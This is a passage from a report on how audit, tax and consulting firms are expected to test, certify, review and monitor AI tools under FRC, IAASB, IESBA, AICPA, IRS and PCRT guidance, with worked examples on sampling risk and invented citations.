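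A firm's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on which files it inspects. Suppose 120 of a firm's 400 audits used a shared prompt, and the prompt left a serious gap in 12 of them. If the firm inspects ten audits picked at random from all 400, it has about a 73% chance of missing all 12. If it picks the ten from the 120 that used the prompt, the chance falls to about 33%. The FRC's December 2026 paper *Designing Proportionate Monitoring Procedures* covers how to decide the purpose, timing and population of a monitoring exercise, according to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*.

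### Searching other engagements for the same error

A firm that finds an AI error in one file has to decide whether to check others. The September amendments to QC 1000 narrowed the duty to do so. As the PCAOB describes the new rule, a firm has to evaluate whether similar deficiencies exist on other engagements only if the deficiency resulted or could result in the team lacking enough appropriate evidence for its conclusion or reaching a wrong overall conclusion.

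Suppose the appliance maker is listed in New York and an inspection finds that the trade study cited in the warranty memo does not exist. If the team relied on the study for its failure rate and had little else, it lacked evidence for the £4 million, and the firm must look for similar cases in its other files. If the team had also tested five years of claims against invoices and used the study only as background, the evidence was probably sufficient without it, and in that case this rule does not require the firm to check other files.

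This is sensible for errors that people make one at a time. A harmless slip by one auditor is a poor reason to reopen hundreds of files, and staff might record fewer small errors if each one set off a large search. A common-cause error is different because its seriousness can vary from file to file. The prompt that added an unnecessary study to the warranty memo may have supplied the only support for an estimate in another audit. The firm's duty to search would then depend on which file it happened to open first.

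The words "could result" more naturally refer to the audit in which the firm found the deficiency, though a cautious firm might ask what the same kind of error could do in any audit.

The firm may still find the other files another way. PCAOB staff explain that every engagement deficiency is also an observation about the quality system, and the firm has to evaluate that observation. If the firm traces the invented study to a prompt in its shared library, the prompt is a fault in the system, and fixing it properly means finding out where else people used it. This works only if the firm investigates the cause of an apparently minor error. A firm that blames a careless preparer will correct only the memo. ISQM 1 relies on a similar judgement, since the firm has to assess how pervasive a deficiency is.

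Searching the firm's archive for one invented title may miss other fabricated references, because models tend to invent a different source each time. The firm would have to list the audits that used the same prompt and model version, if its records show this, and then look up the references in each one. It could start with a sample and check every file if the sample turned up more errors.

### What audit regulators reported in 2026

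IFIAR, the forum of audit regulators, published its latest report on technology in audits in 2026. Its members discussed the subject with the six largest international networks of firms, looked at inspection results, and found that firms are building AI, data analysis and automation into everyday audit work. The South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026) lists benefits the report identifies, including more consistent work across engagements and better detection of unusual or unauthorised transactions. The risks include weak oversight and too much reliance on unchallenged outputs.

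*監査におけるテクノロジーの活用* ("Use of technology in audits", 2026), an executive summary translated by Japan's financial regulator, contains four recommendations to firms. Firms should rework their ISQM 1 processes so that they monitor technology effectively in the global network, the national firm and the engagement team. They should give priority to tools that meet defined, measurable goals and do the most for audit quality. They should also keep improving their governance of how they develop and buy tools, and make sure that auditors stay in control of the technology and remain accountable for the judgements. Regulators have seen some progress since their 2025 report but think that firms need to do more for oversight to keep up.

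The recommendation about measurable goals is the hardest to meet. A firm can easily count how many auditors use a tool or how many hours it saves, but showing that the tool improved audits requires a comparison with audits done without it. Firms seldom publish such comparisons, and IFIAR (2026) does not provide one either. It cautions that its observations rest on information shared with it and are not a comprehensive assessment of how effective the tools are.

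Inspection results raise doubts about the monitoring on which all of this depends. IFIAR's 2025 survey covered inspections of 161 firms' quality systems, and monitoring and remediation were among the areas with the most frequent findings (Ho, 2026, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*). Regulators also found at least one deficiency in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies and similar bodies, or 35%. They deliberately choose risky audits, so the figure overstates the rate for audits in general. About 91% of the inspections concerned financial years ending in 2023 or 2024, when auditors used generative AI much less. The survey therefore contains little evidence about AI errors, but many firms evidently had trouble with monitoring before they started using AI agents.

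Regulators have begun to look at the tools themselves. Canada's audit regulator evaluates how firms develop, certify, deploy and maintain automated tools, according to CPAB's *Technology in the Audit*. Japan's FSA (2026) reported that when IFIAR's members met the heads of the six networks in Paris in April 2026, many participants argued that final judgement and responsibility should stay with the auditor. Few would dispute this principle, but it doesn't specify how much of an agent's work an auditor has to examine before the judgement is the auditor's own.

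### Guidance or binding rules

The IAASB began a project on AI and quality management in June 2025. The project's working hypothesis, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream*, is that the existing standards, with some additional support, could be enough to manage the new risks.

In the second half of 2025, the IAASB held eight roundtables with 243 auditors, regulators, investors, academics and others. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants considered ISQM 1 and its companion for single audits, ISA 220, a strong foundation. They wanted help applying the standards to tools that are opaque, change over time or give different answers to the same question. Some firms already certify tools in tiers, test them repeatedly and have procedures for reporting odd behaviour, but practice varies significantly. Participants expected AI agents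 eventually to run audits from end to end, and considered human oversight non-negotiable.

In December 2025 the board decided to write guidance that binds nobody. The first part, Guide 1, appeared on 11 November 2026. It explains what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life, who is responsible for quality in the firm and on the engagement, and what to consider when identifying risks. According to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the other parts should follow in 2027:

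| Part | Subject | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 2 | What the firm does before it releases a tool | January or February |
| Guide 3 | Use and oversight on engagements | April or May |
| Guide 4, in a combined edition | Monitoring and remediation after release | July or August |

The board's main argument for guidance is speed, because standards can be slow. The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, when GPT-4o was new, and it takes effect two and a half years later. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2024 might already fit agents poorly. Guidance is easier to revise, and the IAASB has said it may change Guide 1 as it writes the others. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) describes a report in which the PCAOB's own technology working group also favoured guidance, along with field tests and room for auditors to experiment.

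Small firms license more of their tools than large firms do, and vendors limit what they disclose about how a tool works to protect their intellectual property. The IAASB heard that this makes leaders of small firms reluctant to buy or license such tools, because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Stricter rules could make them more reluctant, but a clear list of what vendors must disclose could help them, because a small firm has little power to get the information alone. The IAASB cannot regulate vendors, but it could forbid auditors to rely on a tool without certain information, and vendors would then have to provide it to keep their customers.

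Supporters of binding rules can also point to the roundtables' finding that practice varies widely. The firms most likely to follow voluntary guidance are those that are already careful. An inspector can fault a firm for breaching ISQM 1 but not for ignoring a guide, and the standard's general wording leaves a firm plenty of room to argue that a weak control was adequate. The PIOB, which oversees the IAASB in the public interest, has put the use and oversight of non-authoritative material on its list of issues.

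Seven of the 17 members of the IAASB's expert group, which writes the guidance, come from large audit firms and networks, and four come from regulators or their international bodies. The firms know the tools best, so excluding them would make the guides worse, but they would also have to pay for any expensive control the guides recommended.

The IAASB is proposing changes to its binding standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk, partly to deal with automated tools, according to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. ISQM 1, which covers firms' own quality management systems, stays as it is. Its existing wording covers the main AI risks, so the case for rewriting all of it is weak, but there is a stronger case for adding a few specific duties, particularly a duty to look for other errors with the same cause even when the first one found did no harm.

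The guide on monitoring tools after release is not due until the summer of 2027, more than a year after EY's agents came into use in April 2026.

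## Testing an AI tool and reviewing its output in an audit

The IAASB's guide to using AI on an individual audit is not due until April or May 2027, but the FRC's March 2026 guidance already covers much of the subject, from the design of a tool to the auditor's review of its output. The FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and presented it as good practice, not a response to failings in audits. Under the guidance, the firm and the person who signs the audit report remain accountable. The FRC wrote it for the central technical teams that develop AI tools and the methods for using them, so most auditors will encounter it only through their own firm's rules.

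### Three risks to an audit

The FRC separates three risks. A tool may produce a deficient output, such as a false failure rate in the warranty memo. Auditors may misuse a sound output. The firm's methodology, its standing instructions on how to audit, may let teams rely on a tool in a way that auditing standards do not allow.

Output can also be deficient for reasons other than the five faults of language models. Scanning software may misread a contract, or an auditor may upload last year's memo as background although the client has since changed. Errors can also build up across components that each work as designed. If one model summarises a contract, a second condenses the summary and a third turns it into a risk rating, each step can lose a little of the meaning.

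An auditor can misuse an AI tool even when its output is correct. Suppose a tool lists possible risks in the appliance maker's accounts for the team to consider. An auditor who files that list as the finished risk assessment has misused the tool.

A fault in the methodology is harder to notice because nobody on the audit has done anything unusual. In a traditional test, auditors examine a sample of contracts closely. An AI tool can check every contract but may provide less evidence about each one, and the FRC accepts that comparing the two kinds of evidence numerically may be impossible. If the firm's manual wrongly treats a quick scan of 2,000 contracts as a full replacement for close testing of 40, every team that follows the manual will make the same mistake, and a reviewer who checks the file against the manual won't find it.

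### Four kinds of mitigation

The FRC groups the ways to reduce deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and review and oversight by people.

Designers can break a task into smaller steps, send arithmetic to a calculator, make the model cite a numbered passage for every statement, or have a second model criticise the first. A fixed sequence of steps is usually safer than letting an agent plan its own, but it makes the tool less flexible. Training a model further on the firm's own material can improve it in one area but worsen it in others, and it gives the firm less reason to rely on the vendor's tests of the original model.

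Education and governance cover when and how staff may use a tool. The FRC lists reasons for a firm to set stricter rules, including test results that change with the wording of the prompt, trial teams that use the tool inconsistently, and faults that reviewers may not reliably find. Review means checking the final output, while oversight means supervising an agent as it runs, for example by requiring a person to approve an intermediate result before the agent continues.

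The firm first decides how much confidence it needs in an output, based on how auditors will use it, and then how to get that confidence. More of one mitigation can justify less of another. A lighter review may be enough if the tool did consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, but the review should be more extensive if faults are common or staff can greatly influence the result. A firm can also certify a less accurate tool if a person will check everything it produces.

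A stronger mitigation can make up for a weaker one only when both deal with the same fault. Suppose tests show that a tool leaves out one important contract clause in fifty. A manager can catch those omissions by reading the contract, but not by reading only the summary, however carefully. Firms should also be cautious about relying on later human review to justify certifying a weak tool, given how often the doctors and consultants in the experiments accepted wrong answers.

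The FRC's own website has a small example of matching the amount of checking to how an AI output will be used. The web version of the guidance is an AI conversion of the official PDF, and the FRC warns readers that no human has verified it. The risk is reasonable for a convenience copy because anyone who needs the exact wording can open the PDF.

### Certification and retesting

Certification is a firm's own testing and approval of a tool, not a licence from a regulator. According to the FRC, the firm examines what goes into the tool, how it works and what comes out.

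Vendors of language models may not share their training data or the internal workings of their components, so a firm can often examine these only in part. The firm can still check whether the documents the tool searches are complete and accurate, and whether its built-in prompts are clear. It may also be able to get assurance from a third party. It has to make up for what it cannot inspect by testing the outputs more, so it may rely on these tests more than it would for other software.

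The FRC suggests four types of test case. For a tool that looks for limits on liability in supplier contracts, they might look like this:

| Type of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected use | An ordinary contract with one clear clause |
| Edge case | A contract whose limit was removed by a later amendment |
| Diverse cases | Contracts from different industries and in different styles |
| Known weakness | A contract with no limit, to see whether the model invents one |

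Testers will often have to judge the quality of a text rather than mark it right or wrong. The FRC suggests that they use structured criteria to reduce bias, but it sets no pass mark. Because a model's answers vary, a firm should run each case several times, and a tool that finds the amendment in only one of three runs has not passed that case.

Firms approve an AI tool for a particular use, because success at one job is weak evidence of success at another. A model that reliably finds refund clauses may be poor at judging whether £4 million is enough to cover warranty claims. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. Defining the use as "summarising documents" requires fewer approvals than treating minutes, contracts and leases separately, but it requires far more testing. A firm that chose the broad definition and tested the tool only on board minutes would have little reason to trust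 it with a 60-page supplier contract.

A firm can't certify the prompts that auditors write themselves, because those prompts don't exist when it tests the tool. A specialist might write a library prompt that asks for every clause limiting the supplier's liability, with its number and exact wording. An auditor in a hurry might give the same model the same contract and type "anything important in here?", which the firm has not tested. The FRC would have firms either restrict staff to library prompts, which makes the tool less versatile, or review the output more closely. A firm could also collect prompts that auditors wrote during a trial and test the tool on those. This would show how much the wording matters, though it would not certify prompts written later.

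The FRC gives five reasons to certify a tool again:

- an update to a component or an input materially changes its performance
- staff will use it for a materially different purpose
- performance problems appear
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change
- a certain amount of time has passed.

A firm cannot tell whether a new model performs differently until it has tested it, so the practical answer is to keep a fixed set of test cases, run it after every update and repeat the full certification if the results change. The FRC also recommends controlling whether and how updates reach the tool. A firm that runs its own system may be able to keep the old model until the tests are done. A firm that uses an AI feature inside a vendor's product may learn of the change only afterwards, if at all.

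A firm can also release a tool to a few teams before full certification. These teams often carry out the full normal procedure alongside the AI one, which costs extra but lets the firm compare the two on real audits.

### Board minutes

The FRC gives two worked examples, both about a hypothetical firm. In the first, an auditor uses a tool to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings, which auditors read to understand the company and identify risks.

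Software first splits the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed label. A language model then summarises each meeting separately, identifies themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Its prompts instruct it to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind each statement. Auditors cannot write their own prompts, though they can ask a central team about changing one. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but doesn't require perfect accuracy.

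The auditor still has to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. They read the cited passages more closely where the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects the risk assessment. The tool therefore saves less time than a summary normally would, but it can still direct the auditor to the right passages and pick up patterns. For example, the appliance maker's board might have discussed complaints about an oven thermostat in March, June and September, each time as a minor item.

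The firm in the example considered whether a more complex system could produce summaries good enough for the auditor to skip reading the minutes. It decided that current models were too uncertain and that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to get enough confidence. If the auditor had not been reading them, the firm would have tolerated fewer errors when certifying the tool.

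The FRC does not specify whether the auditor should read the minutes before or after the summary. An auditor who has just read a fluent summary may look in the minutes only for the passages it cites and miss what it left out. Reading the minutes first is probably safer, because people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have already formed their own view. However, the auditor then loses some of the summary's help in deciding where to look.

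### Contract selection

In the second example, an AI tool chooses which sales contracts the auditor will test. Auditors often test a sample of contracts to check that a company has recorded its revenue correctly, and they try to pick the ones whose revenue is most likely to be recorded wrongly.

The tool reads every contract and extracts signs of risk. Some are clear, such as a refund term or an unusually long contract. Others need judgement, such as whether the seller has made one promise or several separate ones, which affects when it can record the revenue. The model assesses these against criteria written by specialists. A calculator then adds up a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. The model is supposed to flag contract terms for the auditor when its assessment is uncertain.

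By default, nobody reviews the tool's decision on each contract. The auditor checks only whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and stays alert for signs of trouble while testing the selected contracts. Otherwise, the firm relies on certification. The FRC reasons that the tool's performance in testing is a "good proxy" for its performance in use, because people do not correct each result in either case.

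The firm can compensate for some errors by lowering the score threshold so that the tool selects more contracts. This works well for contracts whose scores are slightly too low, but less well when the model has missed a refund clause altogether, because the contract then gets no points for that clause.

If the tool selects a harmless contract, the auditor wastes an hour and can see why, but if it misses a risky one, nobody reviews that contract. Problems found in the selected contracts may not reveal the omission. Under the current international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, testing items chosen for particular characteristics also provides no evidence about the items left out. The team therefore needs another reason to be satisfied with the remaining revenue, and the FRC allows for other procedures on the same revenue.

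### Evidence that would justify relying on the tests

A firm that wants to use the second arrangement mainly needs to know how many risky contracts the tool misses. Suppose the appliance maker has 2,000 sales contracts, of which 100 deserve close testing. The tool selects 150, including 90 of the 100. It has missed 10% of the risky contracts, yet its overall accuracy would look excellent, because it classified 1,930 contracts, or 96.5%, correctly.

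To measure how often the tool misses risky contracts, experienced auditors would have to read a set of contracts and decide which ones are risky without seeing the tool's answers. If the set contains 59 risky contracts and the tool finds them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 5% of risky contracts. To lower that limit to 1%, the tool would have to find all the risky contracts in a set containing 299. If one contract in 20 is risky, the auditors would have to read about 1,200 contracts to find 59 risky ones. These figures assume that the test contracts resemble the client's and are independent of each other. Sixty contracts based on one template would count as far fewer than sixty independent tests.

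The tool should be compared with the auditors' existing method, which also misses contracts. If experienced auditors choosing by hand would have found 70 of the 100, a tool that finds 90 is an improvement. The FRC's firm makes a similar comparison when it sets its threshold, but it relies on specialists' experience to assume that its risk signs indicate risk. A stronger test would check whether the tool would have selected the contracts in which auditors found revenue errors in past audits.

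Even a well-tested tool can fail on a particular client. The appliance maker might call its refunds "retailer support credits", a phrase absent from the test set. In the FRC's example, it would be sensible for someone to also read 60 of the unselected contracts, chosen at random. If the tool had missed only 10 of the 100 risky contracts, this check would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had missed 90, the chance would be about 94%. The check is therefore likely to reveal a serious failure on a single audit, but to confirm a low error rate the firm could combine the results from many audits.

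A measured miss rate, a fair comparison with manual selection and a check of unselected contracts would together support the second arrangement well. A good result on a vendor's demonstration set would not be enough.

### Accepting more faulty output for less audit risk

The FRC argues that an audit firm may sometimes accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool than from the procedure it replaces. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. If the AI tool is much more powerful when it works, it may lower the expected audit risk even though it fails more often.

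Suppose testing 40 contracts chosen by hand would find a certain misstatement 50% of the time. Suppose also that an AI procedure covering all 2,000 contracts would find it 80% of the time if its output is sound and never if its output is deficient. If the output is deficient in one audit out of ten, the AI procedure finds the misstatement 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). It finds the misstatement more often than the manual test as long as its output is deficient in fewer than 37.5% of audits.

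The arithmetic is sound, but firms rarely have the figures it requires. Nobody measures how often a traditional procedure misses a misstatement, since most missed misstatements are never discovered. The FRC concedes that the evidence from AI and traditional procedures may not be quantitatively comparable. The decision therefore depends on the judgement of the firm, which may save money by using the tool. An average can also hide errors with a common cause, since a faulty update to a shared tool could affect every audit in the same season.

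A defender of the FRC can reply that a firm's old procedure also has an unmeasured error rate. Auditors have only ever offered reasonable assurance, and demanding near-perfect output from AI could leave investors with a worse audit. This is a good reason not to require perfection, but a weaker reason to switch without a comparison, because a firm can run both procedures on the same audits for a year and count what each one finds. If the AI procedure proves clearly better, the firm should be free to use it despite some faulty outputs. The firm would still need at least one other procedure on the same balance that does not depend on the tool, because the common-cause problem would remain.

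### What the engagement partner has to do

The firm certifies the tool, but the engagement partner remains responsible for the audit. The partner's duties come from ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on which the FRC based its rules for individual audits.

Under the standard, the partner is responsible for direction, supervision and review, which roughly means telling the team what to do, following the work as it proceeds and checking the results. New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, explains that the phrase "take responsibility for" lets the partner assign the work to suitable team members. If a requirement doesn't include that phrase, the partner has to meet it personally, though others can supply information.

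The partner must personally determine that the nature, timing and extent of direction, supervision and review suit the engagement and the resources the firm has provided. If an AI tool now drafts most of the working papers, the partner has to consider whether last year's review plan still makes sense. The partner must also determine that the team has the right skills and enough time. If the budget is based on AI halving the work, the team may have too little time to check what the tool produces.

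The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate, and certification can't replace that involvement. A partner may reasonably rely on the firm's tests of how well a tool extracts contract terms, but still has to decide whether the team tested enough revenue.

The partner also cannot rely entirely on the firm's approval of a tool. The partner has to consider what the firm's monitoring has found and report new problems. If the team notices that the contract tool overlooks "retailer support credits", the partner should change the work on this audit and tell the firm promptly, because other partners may be using the same tool.

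The rules on direction, supervision and review leave a gap for the smallest firms. They apply only if the engagement team has members other than the partner, and only individuals count as members. If a sole practitioner has an AI agent do the work of two juniors, the rules do not explicitly require a review of that work, although they would if juniors had done it. The practitioner must still use the tool appropriately and obtain enough evidence for the opinion, so a careful one would check the agent's work anyway.

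### Other guidance and the proposed standards

In October 2026 the AICPA published a practice aid called "AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors". Bacudo (2026) writes in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the partner should understand the tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them correctly. This is more specific than ISA 220, under which a partner may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies. A partner can easily confirm approval, but how well a partner has to understand a language model is less clear. A reasonable minimum would be to know what use the firm approved, which faults appeared in testing and who checks for them.

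The practice aid also covers AI that the client uses, which the FRC's guidance does not. If the appliance maker uses its own model to estimate future warranty claims, the auditor has to assess that model's data and controls before considering what AI the audit team might use. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the aid discusses how the accuracy, completeness and diversity of data affect an AI system's reliability. Bacudo reports that the AICPA will add more on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The aid helps auditors apply existing rules, which still largely govern AI in American audits, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*.

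South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, published its Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 in 2025, before the FRC's guidance on generative AI, and the alert is also non-authoritative. Acts Online's *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that firms must take full responsibility for AI outputs and train their staff in each tool's limits, while auditors keep the final say on professional judgements. The article also advises auditors to document how they exercised scepticism when they reviewed AI-generated evidence. Like the American aid, the alert covers AI in clients' financial reporting (SA Accounting Academy's *IRBA Staff Audit Practice Alert 11*).

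The IAASB's proposed changes to three auditing standards could have more force than the FRC's guidance, because auditors would have to follow the final standards in any country that adopts them. ISA 330 covers how auditors respond to the risks they have identified, ISA 500 covers audit evidence, and ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with what they would expect. The FRC's guidance deals mainly with the tool and leaves each firm to judge how much evidence an AI scan of all 2,000 contracts provides. The three standards are the natural place to settle that question, because they deal with the evidence an auditor needs.

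The drafters first need to decide what their terms cover. The existing standards use several overlapping terms for technology, and the IAASB (2026) lists the scope of terms such as "automated tools and techniques" among its issues. A spreadsheet macro and an agent that reads contracts need very different tests, so a rule that covers both under one term would be either very general or wrong for one of them.

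### Difficulties for smaller firms

The FRC assumes in its examples that a firm has prompt writers, software designers, testers and specialists in audit methodology, but a firm with three partners has none of these. Ian Pay, head of data analytics at ICAEW, the main body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, praises the examples in *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) but says the guidance lacks detail for firms that depend on outside providers of technology and methodology.

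Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, says most AI tools in audits are features added to existing products, so firms need to know what to ask the vendor. He would have liked the FRC to cover this. Useful questions would include which uses the vendor tested, how often the tool missed something, and whether the vendor notifies customers before changing the model.

Clark also complains that the FRC confines automation bias to a single paragraph, though the guidance mentions it in passing in several other places, including the sections on review and oversight. The guidance tells firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any. This gap is more serious for a small firm, which is less likely to have a training department to fill it.

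Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of RSM UK, a member of the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that some readers had found it dense. He advises auditors to focus on the two examples. Accountancy Europe's *Generative AI in audit and assurance* (2026) is a shorter alternative that includes considerations for small firms.

A small firm may have little data for testing an AI tool. Suppose it tries a vendor's tool on 20 risky contracts from old files and the tool finds them all. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be almost 14%. The firm can reasonably use the tool if an auditor also reads the source, as the firm in the FRC's example does with summaries of minutes. That evidence alone would not justify letting the tool choose contracts without review. A large firm with hundreds of test cases may be able to skip some of the reading, and so save more time with the same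 software. Vendors or professional bodies could narrow this difference by testing tools on a shared set of contracts and publishing the miss rates.

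## Consulting, tax and advisory work outside the audit standards

The largest accounting firms earn more from tax and consulting than from audit, and the auditing standards do not cover that work. Firms that give advice have to follow codes of ethics, tax rules, any voluntary standards they have adopted and the contract with the client.

### When a consulting report is called "assurance"

When a ministry commissions an "assurance review" of whether its benefits software follows the law, like the one Deloitte carried out in Australia, the rules that apply depend on what the firm agrees to deliver.

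| What the firm agrees to deliver | Rules for the work | Who might examine the file |
|---|---|---|
| A formal assurance conclusion on whether the software follows the law | ISAE 3000 or a national version of it, and ISQM 1 for the firm | An accountancy body or audit regulator |
| The factual results of an agreed list of checks | ISRS 4400, the standard for such lists, and ISQM 1 for the firm | An accountancy body or audit regulator |
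| Advice from an accounting firm | The accountants' code of ethics, and national consulting standards where they exist | An accountancy body, most likely after a complaint |
| Advice from a firm outside any regulated profession | The contract and any standards the firm has adopted | The client, and a certification auditor if the firm has ISO 9001 |

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It would require the firm to identify the legal criteria, gather enough evidence to judge the software against them and give a formal conclusion. If the firm misquoted a court judgment, the criteria themselves could be wrong. Even so, an outsider might never review the file, because audit regulators concentrate on the audits of listed companies.

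Deloitte described its Australian services as advisory, and some countries have rules for accountants' advisory work as well as their audits. In the United States, the AICPA's consulting standard requires members to plan and supervise the work and to obtain enough relevant data to support their conclusions. In Australia, APES 320 sets quality management requirements for accounting firms' non-assurance services. The AICPA's requirement for relevant data already excludes an invented book, so the larger gap is that no public inspector routinely checks whether firms follow these rules.

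### The accountants' code of ethics

National accountancy bodies base their codes on one written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The code applies to members in consulting and tax as well as in audit. IESBA's revisions on technology took effect in December 2024. Australia added them to its code at the start of 2025 (Tse, *Ensuring accountants’ compliance with new technology revisions*, 2025), so they were in force when Deloitte issued the welfare report.

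Under the revised code, competence includes keeping up with relevant technology. Accountants must take reasonable steps to see that people working under them have proper training and supervision. Where appropriate, they must also tell clients about the limitations of a service and explain what those limitations mean.

Under the code's most specific rule, an accountant who intends to use a tool's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The code sets no minimum accuracy but lists factors to consider, including how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether the inputs are suitable and whether anyone has tested the tool for that purpose. Other factors include who oversees updates and whether the accountant can understand and explain the tool or has access to an expert who can.

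Asking a chatbot to complete Deloitte's citations would have been hard to justify on these factors. The firm's own AI platform and staff training count in its favour, but approval of a platform for general drafting is little evidence that it can supply the missing details of a reference. A consultant could more reasonably use the same tool to reformat complete references, then compare them with the originals.

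In July 2026 IESBA (2026) announced a staff publication on the ethics of emerging technologies, organised around seven characteristics that the staff expect to remain relevant as products change. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) lists them as opacity, non-determinism, data dependence, perpetual adaptivity, autonomy, scalability and speed. Non-determinism means the same question can produce different answers, and scalability means a tool can handle a large volume of work and also make errors on that scale.

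Accountants also have to reconsider a tool when its accuracy declines or when the supplier updates it without full transparency. Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* that they are expected to have or obtain "a sufficient understanding of the technology" before relying on any tool. A consultant can find out where the tool gets its facts, which tasks it has been tested on and when the vendor last changed it. The requirement can hardly include tracing why a language model chose a particular word, since even its developer usually cannot do that.

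The publication creates no new duties. IESBA (2026) reported in slides from June that its technology experts thought adoption was outpacing governance and understanding. IESBA nevertheless plans no further changes to the code for now, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*. It has scheduled guidance specifically on AI for the last quarter of 2026.

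The June 2026 draft from CCAB advises accountants to check every source that an AI tool quotes and to state in the engagement letter how they use AI. They should also fully check AI output before publishing it where others may rely on it. The draft treats pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output as a threat to ethical conduct. An accountant who cannot reduce such a threat to an acceptable level must decline or stop the work. An accountant who later learns that they have been associated with false information must take steps to end that association, which for a consultant would often mean correcting or withdrawing a report.

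CCAB's ethics group used AI to write the draft. It gave several AI tools an earlier CCAB statement as a template, links to professional guidance and the group's own first draft, then combined parts of the results. The group and specialists from each member body checked the text before publication. The published text still has "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". These errors are trivial and probably human, but they got past reviewers who were thinking about exactly this risk.

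The code applies to only part of a typical consulting team. A review of benefits software might involve a lawyer, two programmers and a policy specialist working under a partner who is an accountant. The partner has to supervise them, but an accountancy body cannot discipline the programmers because they are not its members. If the partner isn't an accountant either, the code may apply only through the firm's own membership or policies.

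### A tax memo that cites an invented ruling

Tax advisers have more specific rules because tax authorities and tribunals see some of their work. Suppose the appliance maker's American subsidiary asks whether it can deduct $3 million of expected warranty costs this year, before doing the repairs. A junior adviser asks a chatbot, which drafts a memo that says yes and cites a revenue ruling, the US tax authority's published view of how the law applies to a set of facts. The ruling does not exist, and the answer is wrong because American companies can generally deduct such costs only as they carry out the repairs.

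The AICPA's tax standards have had a section on tools since January 2024. Members may reasonably rely on a tool if they use professional judgement and care, and all their other professional duties still apply. "Tool" covers everything from a printed research guide to AI. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* applies the section to a chatbot and concludes that relying on its answer without review would not be reasonable. Depending on the situation, the adviser might check the logic, the sources, the facts and how the law applies to them. An ordinary spreadsheet function needs much less checking. Members do not have to recalculate everything a tool produces, because the tool would then save them no time.

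Looking up the ruling would show within minutes that it was invented. The adviser would then have to work out the answer again from the actual law, not just substitute a real ruling on warranties and keep the conclusion. Under another AICPA rule, before preparing a return that takes the deduction, a member generally needs a good-faith belief that the position has at least a realistic possibility of succeeding if challenged.

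The Tax Adviser also accepts that a member might reasonably use a chatbot as a second reviewer of their own conclusion. The member should verify that the chatbot is using suitable sources and not merely agreeing. Someone who asked the chatbot to confirm that the $3 million was deductible could easily get a second wrong answer.

Circular 230, a set of binding federal rules, applies to anyone who practises before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whether or not they belong to the AICPA. In June 2026 the IRS office that enforces it issued an alert on AI, which Journal of Accountancy covered in *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. Practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces. Firm leaders must have procedures for training staff, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside tools. The office cited Deloitte's Australian report and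 court cases against lawyers as warnings.

The alert also covers written advice such as the warranty memo. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, an article prepared with the help of an AI tool, reports that practitioners cannot rely on a model's statements without verifying them, and that relying on an opaque system may be unreasonable. Circular 230 already requires written advice to rest on reasonable legal assumptions, and an invented ruling would not be one. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the office also warned that charging for hours AI had saved could be an unconscionable fee. A firm that bills by the hour may therefore have to pass on the savings from faster drafting, but it can still charge for the time it spends checking.

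In Britain, seven professional bodies share a set of conduct rules called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT). ICAEW members who break them risk disciplinary action, according to ICAEW's *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation bodies publish guidance on using AI*. The bodies published guidance on AI in January 2026, and the version from AAT, the association for accounting technicians, is *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026). Under the guidance, members should treat AI output as if a less experienced junior had prepared it, and confirm that any case or statute it cites exists.

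The guidance refers to *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 case in which a taxpayer representing herself cited nine invented tribunal decisions. Ross Martin's *SME Tax Update 29 January 2026* (2026) covers a later tribunal decision, *Elden v HMRC*, in which it was a firm of accountants that had used AI.

Under the British guidance, the junior who drafted the warranty memo should tell senior colleagues about the chatbot, so the reviewer knows to look up the ruling first. The adviser should also be able to explain the conclusion if the client questions it. AAT also warns about software that can prepare and submit a tax return with human review switched off. It recommends caution with a new version of a familiar tool until it has proved at least as good as the old one.

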